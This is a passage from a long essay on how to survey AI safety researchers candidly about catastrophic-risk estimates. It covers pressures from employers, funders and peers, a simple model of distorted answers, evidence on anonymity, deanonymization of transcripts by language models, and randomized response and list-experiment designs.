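Employees who already deal with outsiders are the most likely to drop out of a survey for this reason. They may be more worried than their colleagues or just better informed, so their absence could raise or lower the average risk estimate. Answers to questions about OpenAI would probably skew favorable, because satisfied employees have less to fear from answering. A surveyor with data from before October 2026 could compare the change in OpenAI's response rate with the changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A drop at OpenAI alone would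 suggest that employees were afraid to answer, though a busy month before a product launch could also cause one.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder reported that nobody outside the company knew what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

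There is also evidence that OpenAI's staff speak freely. In July 2026, 394 of them signed a public petition for "pacing", Wang's word for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. But the petition was addressed to the whole industry, and it came before the dismissals.

In their letter, the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. The work with METR continued, and on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named it as one of four organizations that would examine the company's safety work from inside, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get access like an employee's, but many safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't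 be enough* (2026) thought the program fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that Altman had not kept his promise. No public evidence shows that the dismissals led OpenAI to offer less access than Altman promised.

Which opinions are hard to voice depends on the employer. An employee of a nonprofit that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe might come to think the risk is 0.5 percent. Saying so would undermine the nonprofit's reason to exist, so she might keep it to herself, for much the same reasons as an OpenAI employee who thinks her company is reckless.

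### What grantees say about funders

Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy together provided more than 80 percent of the 2025 money in Manifund's table of AI safety grants, and most of that came from Coefficient. A researcher who falls out with Coefficient therefore has few other places to apply. Even if she doesn't think its staff are vindictive, she may be careful around them because she can't rule it out.

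The best-known complaint comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who in December 2021 published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how academics study threats to humanity's survival. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers and funders use, that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some senior scholars had urged them not to publish it, often saying that criticizing central figures would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Cremer added that she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified.

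That admission means the pressure came from other researchers' guesses about a funder, and no funder had threatened anyone. A little over a year later, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs posted *Doing EA Better*, a much longer critique of the same community and its funding. They too acted on what they expected to happen, staying anonymous because they feared damaging their careers.

Funders have sometimes paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. One of the two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who attacked a popular argument that AI systems will suddenly stop behaving as their developers intended. A second-place prize went to an essay arguing that a form of AI deception feared by many safety researchers has less than a 1 percent chance of arising by default. The prizes show that a skeptic could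 get money from the field's largest funder. They are weaker evidence that the funder would give money to someone who thinks its own staff have bad judgment, which is a more personal criticism.

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. He criticized Open Philanthropy at length in public during years when it was one of Lightcone's main funders. The support ended after 2024, when Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation withdrew from several areas of work. Moskovitz explained that such grants took the foundation's time and energy and hurt its reputation, in addition to using its money. Habryka's criticism may have contributed to the loss of funding, but the evidence somewhat favors the view that it didn't, since he kept the funding through years of criticism and the foundation dropped whole areas rather than a single critic.

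The Survival and Flourishing Fund's reversal on John Wentworth is a more direct case of a funder reacting to what a researcher said. The fund cited a conflict with its values, rather than criticism of a funder or an unwelcome risk estimate. But other applicants now know that their public statements can count against them.

Funders probably push researchers' stated risk estimates toward the middle. An applicant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent weakens the case for funding her project. So does one who puts it at 99 percent, unless she can explain why her project would help when catastrophe is almost certain. An estimate somewhere between 5 and 50 percent makes the problem sound both serious and solvable. But many researchers sincerely hold views in that range, so a survey full of such answers isn't enough to show that funders influenced them.

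### Sounding like a crank, sounding like a believer

Colleagues usually can't fire a researcher, but she sees them every day and cares what they think. One respondent to a 2020 survey on AI risk recalled feeling odd about giving a 65 percent probability to events that they expected many respected colleagues to put at 10 percent, but gave their true number anyway. In two conversations with people who seemed likely to find high numbers off-putting, the same person gave lower probabilities than usual for powerful AI arriving within ten years. They noticed this afterward and hadn't done it on purpose.

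Researchers who call a danger unlikely but worth worrying about sound like sober scientists, while those who call it likely can sound like doomsday preachers. High estimates also take more work to defend. A researcher who says 60 percent at dinner may have to explain her reasoning at length, whereas she could say 2 percent and change the subject.

Researchers may also understate the risk for reasons other than reputation. They may fear that an alarming figure would cause panic, and that frightened governments would write bad laws or race each other to build the technology first. Some people in the field think a similar fear of panic led scientists and institutions to play down COVID-19 in early 2020. A policy researcher may also give a lower figure so that officials keep listening to her and she can use her influence to reduce the risk.

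The motives to overstate the risk are just as ordinary. A higher risk makes a safety researcher's work more important, and several have admitted that this motive affects them. In an office where most people say 50 percent, someone who says 3 percent has to defend that answer. A researcher who has campaigned for a pause and then becomes less worried may hesitate, out of loyalty, to give a lower number that the other side could quote. Opponents of regulation may likewise be slow to admit that a new result has alarmed them.

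Estimates of the risk from AI differed greatly between organizations in a 2021 survey. This could be because colleagues influence each other, or because people choose where to work based on their views. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent is less likely to give up a good career to reduce it, so safety organizations would have worried staff even if everyone there answered candidly. To tell the two explanations apart, a surveyor could ask people for their estimates before they join and again a year later. If newcomers' estimates move toward the organization's average, colleagues are having some effect, though that may just be because they have good arguments.

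### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics who accuse AI companies of hype think the main pressure on staff is to exaggerate. They argue that warning that AI might end the world also advertises it, because the warning implies that the technology is powerful enough to be useful to businesses. They also argue that talk of extinction invites rules that favor the leading companies and draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

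Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google for a decade, replied on X that he had left the company so that he could speak freely about the threat. His answer is convincing about himself, since he gave up a job to say what Ng thought companies wanted people to say, but it does not clear the people who stayed. Some of them, however, were worried before they had anything to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

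In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's opposition counts against the claim that it warns of danger in order to be regulated. It fits better with the narrower claim that a company likes to sound concerned but doesn't want to give anything up.

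The charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing is also more plausible for some statements than for others. A chief executive who tells investors that his next model will be frighteningly capable is helping the share price. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence seems unlikely to attract customers. And if Kokotajlo's account is right, OpenAI's communications staff were holding back research on risk, which they would have had little reason to do if they saw it as good advertising.

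A warning can be useful to a company and still be sincere, so the company's profit from it is weak evidence that it is insincere. But the theory that such warnings are marketing makes a prediction that surveys can test. Staff who exaggerate for their employer's benefit should give lower estimates of risk when nobody can identify them, while staff who play down their fears to avoid looking foolish should give higher ones.

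### A model of a bent answer

A small model helps to show how much anonymity might change. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. A respondent believes the risk is b. Her audience would most like to hear n, and she thinks there is a chance q that the audience will find out which answer is hers. Whatever number r she reports, she feels some discomfort at being dishonest, (r − b)², and expects some disapproval, q(r − n)². If honesty and approval matter equally to her, she chooses the r that makes the sum of the two as small as possible:

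r = (b + qn) / (1 + q)

A respondent's answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what her audience wants to hear, with more weight on the audience the more likely she is to be identified. The table shows the results for a respondent who believes the risk is 30 percent.

| Chance of being identified (q) | Her answer if the audience wants 10% | Her answer if the audience wants 60% |
|---|---|---|
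| 1 (attributed statement) | 20% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 33% |
| 0 (perfect anonymity) | 30% | 30% |

Cutting the chance of identification from certainty to one in ten removes most of the distortion in either direction, but only if respondents believe the chance is that low. A respondent who doubts that the survey is anonymous will still answer as if identification were likely, even if the surveyor has made it impossible.

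Pressure also makes a field look more united than it is. Suppose two researchers believe 5 and 60 percent, and their audience wants to hear 10 percent and is certain to identify them. If each publicly gives a number halfway between their own belief and what the audience wants, they report 7.5 and 35 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 55 points to 27.5.

Pressures can also cancel out. Suppose the respondent who believes 30 percent has two audiences, an employer who wants 10 and colleagues who want 50, and both will certainly see her answer. If each matters as much to her as honesty does, she reports the average of the three numbers, (30 + 10 + 50) / 3, which is 30. Her answer is candid even though both audiences are pressuring her. Agreement between public and anonymous estimates therefore doesn't show that nobody feels pressure.

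The model leaves out the option of skipping the question, which is the easiest way to deal with an unwelcome belief. It also assumes that everyone cares equally about approval. If approval matters twice as much as honesty, the respondent facing an audience that wants 10 percent reports about 17 percent under her own name instead of 20. Someone like Hubinger seems to care much less about approval.

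### What anonymity cannot fix

The model predicts perfect candor under perfect anonymity because it assumes that respondents bend their answers only out of fear of what the audience will think of them. But some respondents care more about what the audience will think of AI, and they answer strategically to move the published figure. Anonymity doesn't prevent this and may make it easier, since nobody can ask them to defend an implausible number.

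In a survey of 44 people, the size of one well-known survey from 2021, a respondent who believes the risk is 30 percent but answers 100 raises the mean by 1.6 points. Five people who do the same could raise a reported mean from 30 percent to 38. A respondent with the same belief who wants to lower the mean can answer no lower than zero, which reduces it by only 0.7 points. As long as most honest answers are below 50 percent, people who exaggerate the risk can move the mean more than those who play it down.

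The median, the middle answer when all 44 are in order, is much harder to move. If one person changes their answer from 30 to 100, the median moves by at most one place in the ranking, and the next answer up is often the same number because people like round numbers. A surveyor who expects strategic answers should report the median first, with the spread of answers next to it, so readers can see any cluster at 100 percent.

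Headlines such as "half of researchers see at least a 10 percent risk" are easier to manipulate than they look. A respondent who puts the risk at 8 percent can raise that share by 2.3 percentage points by answering 10, which would not look suspicious.

A few people who exaggerate a lot barely move the median, but many people who each adjust their answers slightly in the same direction can. If all 44 respondents give answers 5 points below their true estimates to make the field seem level-headed, the median also falls by 5 points, and the answers still look normal.

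## Promising anonymity and keeping it

A promise of anonymity should ease respondents' fear of employers, funders and colleagues, but only if they believe it. The surveyor also has to keep the promise, which is difficult in such a small field. A city and job title, or an unusual opinion in a comment box, may be enough to identify a researcher.

### Does anonymity change answers?

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates. They promised some of the students anonymity and others only confidentiality. They had separate evidence about whether 79 of the students had cheated, so they could check those students' answers. Of those who had cheated, 74 percent admitted it under anonymity and 25 percent under confidentiality. At those rates, if 40 percent of a group had cheated, about 30 percent of the group would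 admit it under anonymity and about 10 percent under confidentiality. Telling students that a behavior was common or rare made no difference.

Few experiments can check answers against the truth like this. Most compare two groups and assume that the group admitting to more embarrassing things is more honest. That assumption helps little with risk estimates, because a high estimate may be embarrassing in some workplaces and expected in others.

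Soldiers are a closer match for employees who worry about their careers. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* describes a study of U.S. soldiers who completed a routine, non-anonymous mental health check on returning from deployment. When soldiers took the screening tests anonymously, they were two to four times as likely to report problems. Christopher Warner, one of the researchers, said soldiers worried about what seeking help would do to their careers. But these soldiers were answering their own employer. An AI safety researcher has less to fear from an outside surveyor, so anonymity probably changes her answers less.

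Other evidence is less encouraging. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, mailed questions about sexual abuse, drinking and other sensitive subjects to 324 male veterans. They assigned each man at random to one of three levels of privacy:

- a visible code on the questionnaire, which could identify him
- a code on the return envelope only, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival
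- no code on either, and a separate postcard to report that he had replied

Response rates were 56, 63 and 62 percent, differences that could easily be due to chance. The share of respondents who reported sexual abuse ranged from 14 to 33 percent, but the highest figure came from the middle group. With only about 65 replies per group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect of privacy.

Murdoch and colleagues suggest that privacy may affect who answers more than how honestly they answer. The same could happen in AI safety. Suppose an anonymous survey finds a median risk estimate of 30 percent and a survey that publishes names finds 15. Researchers might give higher numbers when they are anonymous, or the most worried researchers might reply only if they can do so anonymously. A surveyor could test which explanation is right by getting people to agree to take part before randomly assigning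 them an anonymous or a confidential form. Some might still drop out on seeing the form, but she could count how many did so in each group.

In the veterans' trial, payment affected the response rate more than privacy did. Raising the payment from $10 to $20 increased the response rate from 53 to 68 percent. The cash came with the first mailing, so respondents didn't have to identify themselves to collect it. Online surveyors who email gift cards should collect the email addresses on a form separate from the survey.

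Anonymity may also make people careless. *Your Attention Please! Careless Responding as a Threat to Data Quality* (Bowling, 2021) lists identifying respondents as one way to prevent careless answers. Such answers can bias risk estimates, because numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 pull the average toward 50. If careful answers average 20 percent and one respondent in ten answers at random, the average rises to 23 percent. Bowling's other remedies, rewarding careful answers and giving respondents some human contact, don't require storing names with the answers. A short questionnaire probably helps too.

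### How much to promise

A long promise of privacy can make people less willing to take part in a survey. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, tested this in three experiments in West Germany. In one, they wrote to residents of Viernheim about a harmless-sounding survey called "Citizen 1988". Half the letters stressed confidentiality and came with a data protection leaflet. Of the people they could reach, 22 percent of those sent the leaflet agreed to take part, compared with 42 percent of those who weren't.

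Another of the experiments suggests why. Students who received the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions than other students, and thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands. Apparently they assumed that nobody would promise so much privacy without a reason. A single sentence about anonymity had no such effect.

These surveys covered harmless subjects, but many questions for AI safety researchers are sensitive. Eleanor Singer and two colleagues later pooled the available experiments in a meta-analysis, *Confidentiality assurances and response*, and found that assurances improved response slightly, and only when the questions were sensitive.

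U.S. statistical agencies interviewed about 150 people and reached a compromise between short and detailed confidentiality statements. *A Proposed Model for Tailoring Confidentiality Information* (Edgar, Ridolfo and colleagues, 2018) reports that a short, direct statement satisfied some people while others wanted more detail. The extra detail reassured some and worried others. An online survey can put one or two sentences on the first page and the rest behind a link. Many people will skim even the short version, but AI safety researchers may read it more closely, since some of them know a lot about how data leaks.

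### Who can see the raw answers

A confidential survey lets the surveyor ask what a puzzling answer meant, send reminders only to people who haven't replied, compare one person's estimates from year to year, and delete the answers of someone who withdraws. *The online survey in qualitative research* (2025) notes that most studies now let participants withdraw until a set date, which requires a way to find their data. An anonymous survey can also allow withdrawal if the form shows each respondent a random code at the end. Anyone who changes her mind can then send in the code from a throwaway email address.

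If the surveyor chooses confidentiality, somebody has to keep the list that links names to answers. In AI safety, that should be somebody outside the field, such as a university survey center. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a comparison of interview formats, quotes a participant who held back details about a source of guilt because they knew several people at the university running the study, one of whom was part of the story. A researcher who receives a survey from someone she met on a fellowship may hold back for the same reason. A court can also order a surveyor to hand over a list of names, a risk she can avoid by not making one.

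The company that runs the survey software also holds the answers, so Google DeepMind staff may hesitate to criticize their employer on a Google form. Analysis raises the same problem, because a surveyor who pastes comments into ChatGPT or Claude sends them to OpenAI or Anthropic.

She can avoid this by running a language model on her own computer. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on interview transcripts, and one found over 91 percent of the sensitive details. She would still have to check by hand. If a transcript has ten such details and the model has a 91 percent chance of finding each, it will find all ten only 39 percent of the time.

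Survey software often records identifying details that the surveyor didn't ask for. It may store internet addresses, which can reveal that someone answered from her employer's network. Some tools make people sign in so that they can't answer twice, and personal invitation links show who sent each reply. The surveyor should turn these features off before the first reply arrives. She should also suggest that people answer on their own phones, because employers can monitor work laptops. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* acknowledges that full anonymity is hard to achieve, and recommends telling respondents that nobody will store their email address with their answers.

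### How few details identify a researcher

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about 87 percent of Americans. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites this as a classic warning about data with the names removed. AI safety is such a small field that much vaguer details are enough to identify a researcher.

Take 600 researchers, roughly the number who do technical safety work full time. A survey asks for their employer (10 options), role (3), years of experience (4) and region (4). Each question seems harmless, but together they allow 10 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 480 combinations, or cells. If each person is equally likely to fall into any of k cells, the chance that a given person in a group of n is alone in her cell is

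(1 − 1/k)^(n − 1)

With 600 people and 480 cells, the chance that a person is alone in their cell is about 29 percent. If 120 of the 600 respond, the chance that a respondent is the only one in their cell rises to about 78 percent. The table compares these figures with those for shorter sets of questions.

| Background questions | Cells | Researchers per cell | Alone in the whole field | Alone among 120 respondents |
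|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, role, experience, region | 480 | 1.25 | 29% | 78% |
| Employer, role, region | 120 | 5 | 0.7% | 37% |
| Employer type (3), role, experience | 36 | 17 | almost 0% | 3.5% |
| Employer type (3), role | 9 | 67 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

About 172 of the 600 researchers have a combination of those four answers that no one else in the field shares. This is the more serious problem, because anyone with a good directory of the field could name them. A respondent whose combination is unique only among the respondents has some protection, since other people who fit her description may not have replied. But if she mentions that she took the survey, a colleague who knows her role and experience can find her row in the data and read all her other answers.

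Real researchers cluster in some cells, which leaves the people who most need protection more exposed. A junior researcher at a large company in San Francisco may share her cell with dozens of others, while the only manager in the same company's Paris office has a cell to himself. Clustering doesn't necessarily raise the overall share of people who are alone in their cells, but it shifts the risk to people with unusual jobs, who tend to be senior and may know the most about what their employer does.

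Even the nine-cell version can fail for this reason. About 85 technical safety researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one in twenty is a manager, the cell for company managers holds about four people rather than 67. At a response rate of 20 percent, probably only one of the four would reply. A surveyor should therefore estimate the size of each cell before choosing the questions, and merge the small cells.

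A surveyor can still reveal individual answers when she publishes the results. Suppose she reports that 12 company employees put the risk at 20 percent on average, and elsewhere that the 11 who are not managers put it at 15 percent on average. Readers can then calculate that the one manager's estimate was 12 × 20 − 11 × 15 = 75 percent. If she reports that all four members of a team distrust their employer, readers know what each of them answered even without the raw data. Under the protocol for *Project YOURLIFE*, a survey of young people about relationships and sex, a school does not receive a result if every student in a group gives the same sensitive answer. Surveys of AI safety researchers could use the same rule.

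### What comments give away

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The interviewer had told the largest group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, contacted Anthropic within a day. She had looked at the 125 interviews with scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that 24 of the scientists mentioned published work, and that language models with web search found the exact publications for six of them. Some were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional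 courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By January 8 it had clarified the description of the dataset but done nothing more.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct, though they had no list of true names to check against. To get firmer numbers, they tested it on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, and the system still identified 226 users (67 percent) and named the wrong person for 25. People who link to their own LinkedIn profiles are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so the rate for truly pseudonymous accounts is probably lower.

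Wen and Li went through all 1,250 transcripts and verified matches for 43, or 3.4 percent. They too had no true names to check against, so they created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of these. Three models could name 15 to 28 percent from their training alone, without searching the web. The real people had all introduced themselves on Reddit to take questions from strangers, so they were unusually easy to find. But many AI safety researchers also have a long public record of papers and forum posts.

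Deleting names from a text is weak protection. After Wen and Li used standard software to mask names in 143 interviews that at least one model had previously identified, at least one model still identified 85 percent of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75 to 34 percent. But a surveyor can hardly publish false details as evidence of what researchers think.

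Wrong identifications can also do harm. When a model found the right name in its search results but gave another answer, it named a different person 82 percent of the time. A manager trying to find out who wrote a critical comment could blame an employee who never took the survey.

The rates for interviews don't apply directly to surveys, because a survey comment may be only a sentence long. But someone trying to identify a respondent in an AI safety survey has to consider only about 1,100 people instead of everyone on the internet, and Lermen and colleagues note that a smaller pool makes matching easier. The risk also grows with time. Li left one scientist out of the count because the project they described was probably still under review, and the match may be easy once the paper appears.

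A surveyor can reduce the risk by leaving the opening answer, where people describe their work, out of the published material. In the artificial interviews, that answer contained 48 percent of all the personal details, so omitting it would remove many clues and lose little of value. The surveyor can also report themes instead of quotations. If she publishes comments, she should separate them from the rest of each person's answers, so that a reader who recognizes who wrote a comment doesn't also learn that person's risk estimate.

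### Checking that respondents are real

If anyone with the link can answer, people who want to skew the result can fill in the survey many times. The surveyor needs to know that each respondent is an AI safety researcher who has answered only once, but not which researcher gave which answer.

The veterans' trial solved this problem for a paper survey by using envelopes and postcards. With the envelopes, respondents had to trust staff not to look at the code and the answers together. The postcards didn't require that trust, but a person could return the postcard without the questionnaire, or send in two questionnaires.

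An online surveyor could list known researchers and have an outside organization email each of them a random single-use code. The organization would keep no record of who got which code, and the surveyor would never see the emails. A respondent could still give her code away, but only one person could use it. A separate "I have finished" page would replace the postcard and stop the reminders. Organizers of open letters have a similar problem with anonymous signatures. Some survey methods, such as randomized response, hide the true answer even from the surveyor.

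Murdoch and colleagues also wanted to compare the men who replied with those who didn't. They put a sticker on each questionnaire with a code for a few broad facts, such as age group and branch of service, that thousands of veterans shared. An AI safety survey could do the same by sending one link to everyone at companies and another to everyone at nonprofits, which would give a response rate for each group without a question about employers. But the sticker looked like part of a return address. A surveyor should tell respondents about the two links, because some will notice, and discovering a hidden code would make them doubt the rest of the promise.

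### Two surveys of this field

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Of the 51 people who responded, 25 worked at AI companies. The survey ran alongside a workshop for the same group of experts. Field surveyed a much broader group and made a simpler promise of anonymity.

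| | Schuett and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|
| People invited and responses | 92 invited, 51 responses | 1,090 invited, 111 responses |
| Promise | Anonymous responses, with the safeguards explained in the consent form | "We are not collecting any personal information" |
| Background questions | Gender and sector | Type of work and years of experience |
| Names published | 33, with permission | None |
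| Background data published | Group totals and averages | Group averages and a chart of experience by type of work |
| Comments published | Suggestions, reworded | A selection, word for word |

To protect anonymity, Schuett and colleagues collected names and views in separate online forms and asked people which sector they worked in rather than which company. Respondents decided whether to be listed as participants only after they had seen all the questions. More than half of the people invited responded, though personal contacts and reminders may have contributed as much to that as the privacy measures.

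Anyone who copies this design should check whether both forms record the time. Fifty-one people answered over 13 days, or about four a day, so matching the times on the two forms could link many of the names to the views.

The list of names also reveals a little about people's answers. No respondent disagreed that companies should assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it, so readers know that none of the 33 named people did. That won't get anyone into trouble, but unanimous agreement with "My employer ignores safety warnings" could, and the participants agreed to be listed without seeing the results.

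Eleven of the 33 gave their affiliation as Google DeepMind, one as Anthropic and none as OpenAI. The questionnaire didn't ask which company respondents worked for, so the published results don't show how many OpenAI staff took part or whether any were afraid to be named.

Field's promise was not quite accurate, since type of work and years of experience are personal information, even if neither identifies anyone by itself. Readers can also infer from the published averages how many safety researchers they cover. Each of Field's nine averages for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.29 is 30/7), so they almost certainly come from seven people, fewer than the ten or so that the percentages in the paper suggest.

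With a group that small, readers can work backward from an average to individual answers. One statement was that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. The safety researchers' average was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so their seven answers add up to 9. Either two people chose 2 and five chose 1, or one person chose 3 and six chose 1. In both cases, at least five strongly disagreed and nobody agreed. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, so a colleague who knows that a fellow was among the seven also knows roughly what she answered. That answer would embarrass few people at a safety fellowship, but an answer about the fellowship itself might.

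Field also published some comments with their original spelling mistakes, which someone who often reads the respondent's emails might recognize. Rewording comments, as Schuett and colleagues did with suggestions, loses some of the flavor but hides the respondent's style.

Most people who survey this field cannot guarantee that their surveys are anonymous. They could instead begin with a promise they can keep, such as "We do not record your name, email address or internet address." A linked page could add that they publish figures only for groups of at least ten and reword all comments. It should also warn respondents that a colleague might still recognize an unusual opinion as theirs.

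## Questions that hide the individual's answer

A researcher who kept quiet at work because she feared her employer may not admit this in a survey, even an anonymous one, if she doesn't trust the surveyor. Since the 1960s statisticians have designed questions that need less trust, because they let the surveyor estimate how many people have done something without learning whether any particular respondent has. These questions make the results less precise, which is a serious drawback in a field of about 1,100 people.

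No published survey of AI safety researchers appears to have used randomized response or a list experiment, the two best-known designs for hiding an individual's answer. To see whether a survey should use one, suppose the statement "I have withheld a safety concern for fear of my employer" is true of 30 percent of researchers, and 120 of them answer the survey.

### Warner's randomized response

Stanley Warner published the first of these designs in 1965. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys*, an online lecture, explains it with a spinner, but two coins also work:

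1. The survey shows two statements. Statement A is "I have withheld a safety concern for fear of my employer." Statement B is "I have never withheld a safety concern for fear of my employer."
2. The respondent tosses two coins where nobody can see them. If both land heads, she responds to B. Otherwise she responds to A.
3. She answers "true" or "false" without saying which statement she was responding to.

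The chance of getting statement A, which Warner calls p, is 0.75. Some "true" answers come from people who have withheld a concern and got A, and the rest from people who haven't and got B. If π is the share who have withheld a concern, the share who answer "true" should be

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The surveyor knows p and can count λ, so she can solve for π:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 48 of the 120 respondents answer "true", λ is 0.40 and the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30 percent.

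The protection is only partial. Of the 36 respondents who have withheld a concern, about 27 get statement A and answer "true". Of the 84 who haven't, about 21 get statement B and also answer "true". An employer who saw one of these 48 answers could put the chance that the employee had withheld a concern at 56 percent, up from 30 percent before seeing it, though the employee could still plausibly deny having done so.

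Later designs are easier for respondents. In forced response, a coin flip determines who must say "yes" regardless of the truth and who should answer honestly. The crosswise model needs no coin because it pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. The respondent says only whether her two answers are the same or different. Anyone who knows her mother's birth month can work out her answer to the sensitive question.

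In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found "surprisingly few applications" of the method in the half century after Warner proposed it.

### The list experiment

A list experiment hides the answer in a count. The surveyor splits the respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list with the sensitive statement added:

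- I have moved to another country for a job.
- I have reviewed a conference paper in the past year.
- I have taken a university course in philosophy.
- I have managed a team of more than five people.
- I have withheld a safety concern for fear of my employer. (long list only)

Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the average count is 1.8 for the short list and 2.1 for the long one, the difference of 0.3 means the sensitive statement is true of about 30 percent of respondents.

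Anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her, because all five are. The surveyor can make this rare by choosing harmless statements that seldom apply to the same person.

### What 120 respondents can show

If a survey were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the estimates would fall within the 95 percent margin of error of the true value. For the example question, the list experiment has two groups of 60, and the counts in each group have a variance of about 1.

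| Method | Arithmetic | 95% margin | Respondents needed to match the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 120) | 8 points | 120 |
| Warner's method, p = 0.75 | 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 120) / 0.5 | 18 points | about 550 |
| List experiment | 1.96 × √(1/60 + 1/60) | 36 points | about 2,300 |

If the surveyor asked directly and everyone answered honestly, the estimate would usually fall between 22 and 38 percent. With Warner's method, it could easily be 15 or 45 percent. With the list experiment, it could be near zero or above 50 percent. To match the direct question's precision, the list experiment would need twice as many people as work in AI safety.

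QuantEcon splits the variance of Warner's estimate into a part from sampling and a part from the randomizing device. In this example, the coins account for 78 percent of the variance. Even if all of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers took part, eliminating sampling error, the coins would still leave a margin of error of about 7 points.

The surveyor can reduce the noise by raising p, but this also weakens the protection.

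| Chance of getting statement A (p) | 95% margin | Chance that someone who answers "true" has withheld a concern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 points | 39% |
| 0.75 | 18 points | 56% |
| 0.9 | 11 points | 79% |
| 1 (direct question) | 8 points | 100% |

A precise estimate is no use if respondents lie. Suppose some of the 36 people who have withheld a concern deny it when asked directly, but everyone answers honestly under Warner's method. The direct question becomes less accurate than Warner's method when more than a quarter of the 36 lie, which lowers its estimate by about 8 percentage points. A list experiment becomes worthwhile only if about 60 percent of them lie.

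In larger surveys, Warner's method can be more accurate than direct questioning. QuantEcon works through a case with 1,000 respondents and a true rate of 60 percent. Even if only one in ten of the people with something to hide lies when asked directly, Warner's method with p = 0.7 has less than half the mean squared error of direct questioning. Mean squared error combines bias and noise.

### Tests against the truth

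These methods depend on people understanding and following the instructions. In most tests of them, as in most experiments on anonymity, researchers treat more confessions as a sign of more honesty, but in a few studies they know the true answer.

In November 2011 Mississippi voters rejected a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll the day before had suggested it would pass. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2015), Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro phoned people who had voted in 19 counties where 65.3 percent of the vote was against the amendment. When asked directly, only 30 percent said they had voted against it and 45 percent said they had voted for it. Most of the others wouldn't say or didn't know.

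The list experiment came closer. Its sensitive item was having voted for the amendment. The average count was 1.54 for the short list and 2.11 for the long one, so about 56 percent had apparently voted for the amendment and 44 percent against. The 95 percent confidence interval for votes against was wide, from 31 to 57 percent, even though 1,352 people took part, which is more than the number who work in AI safety.

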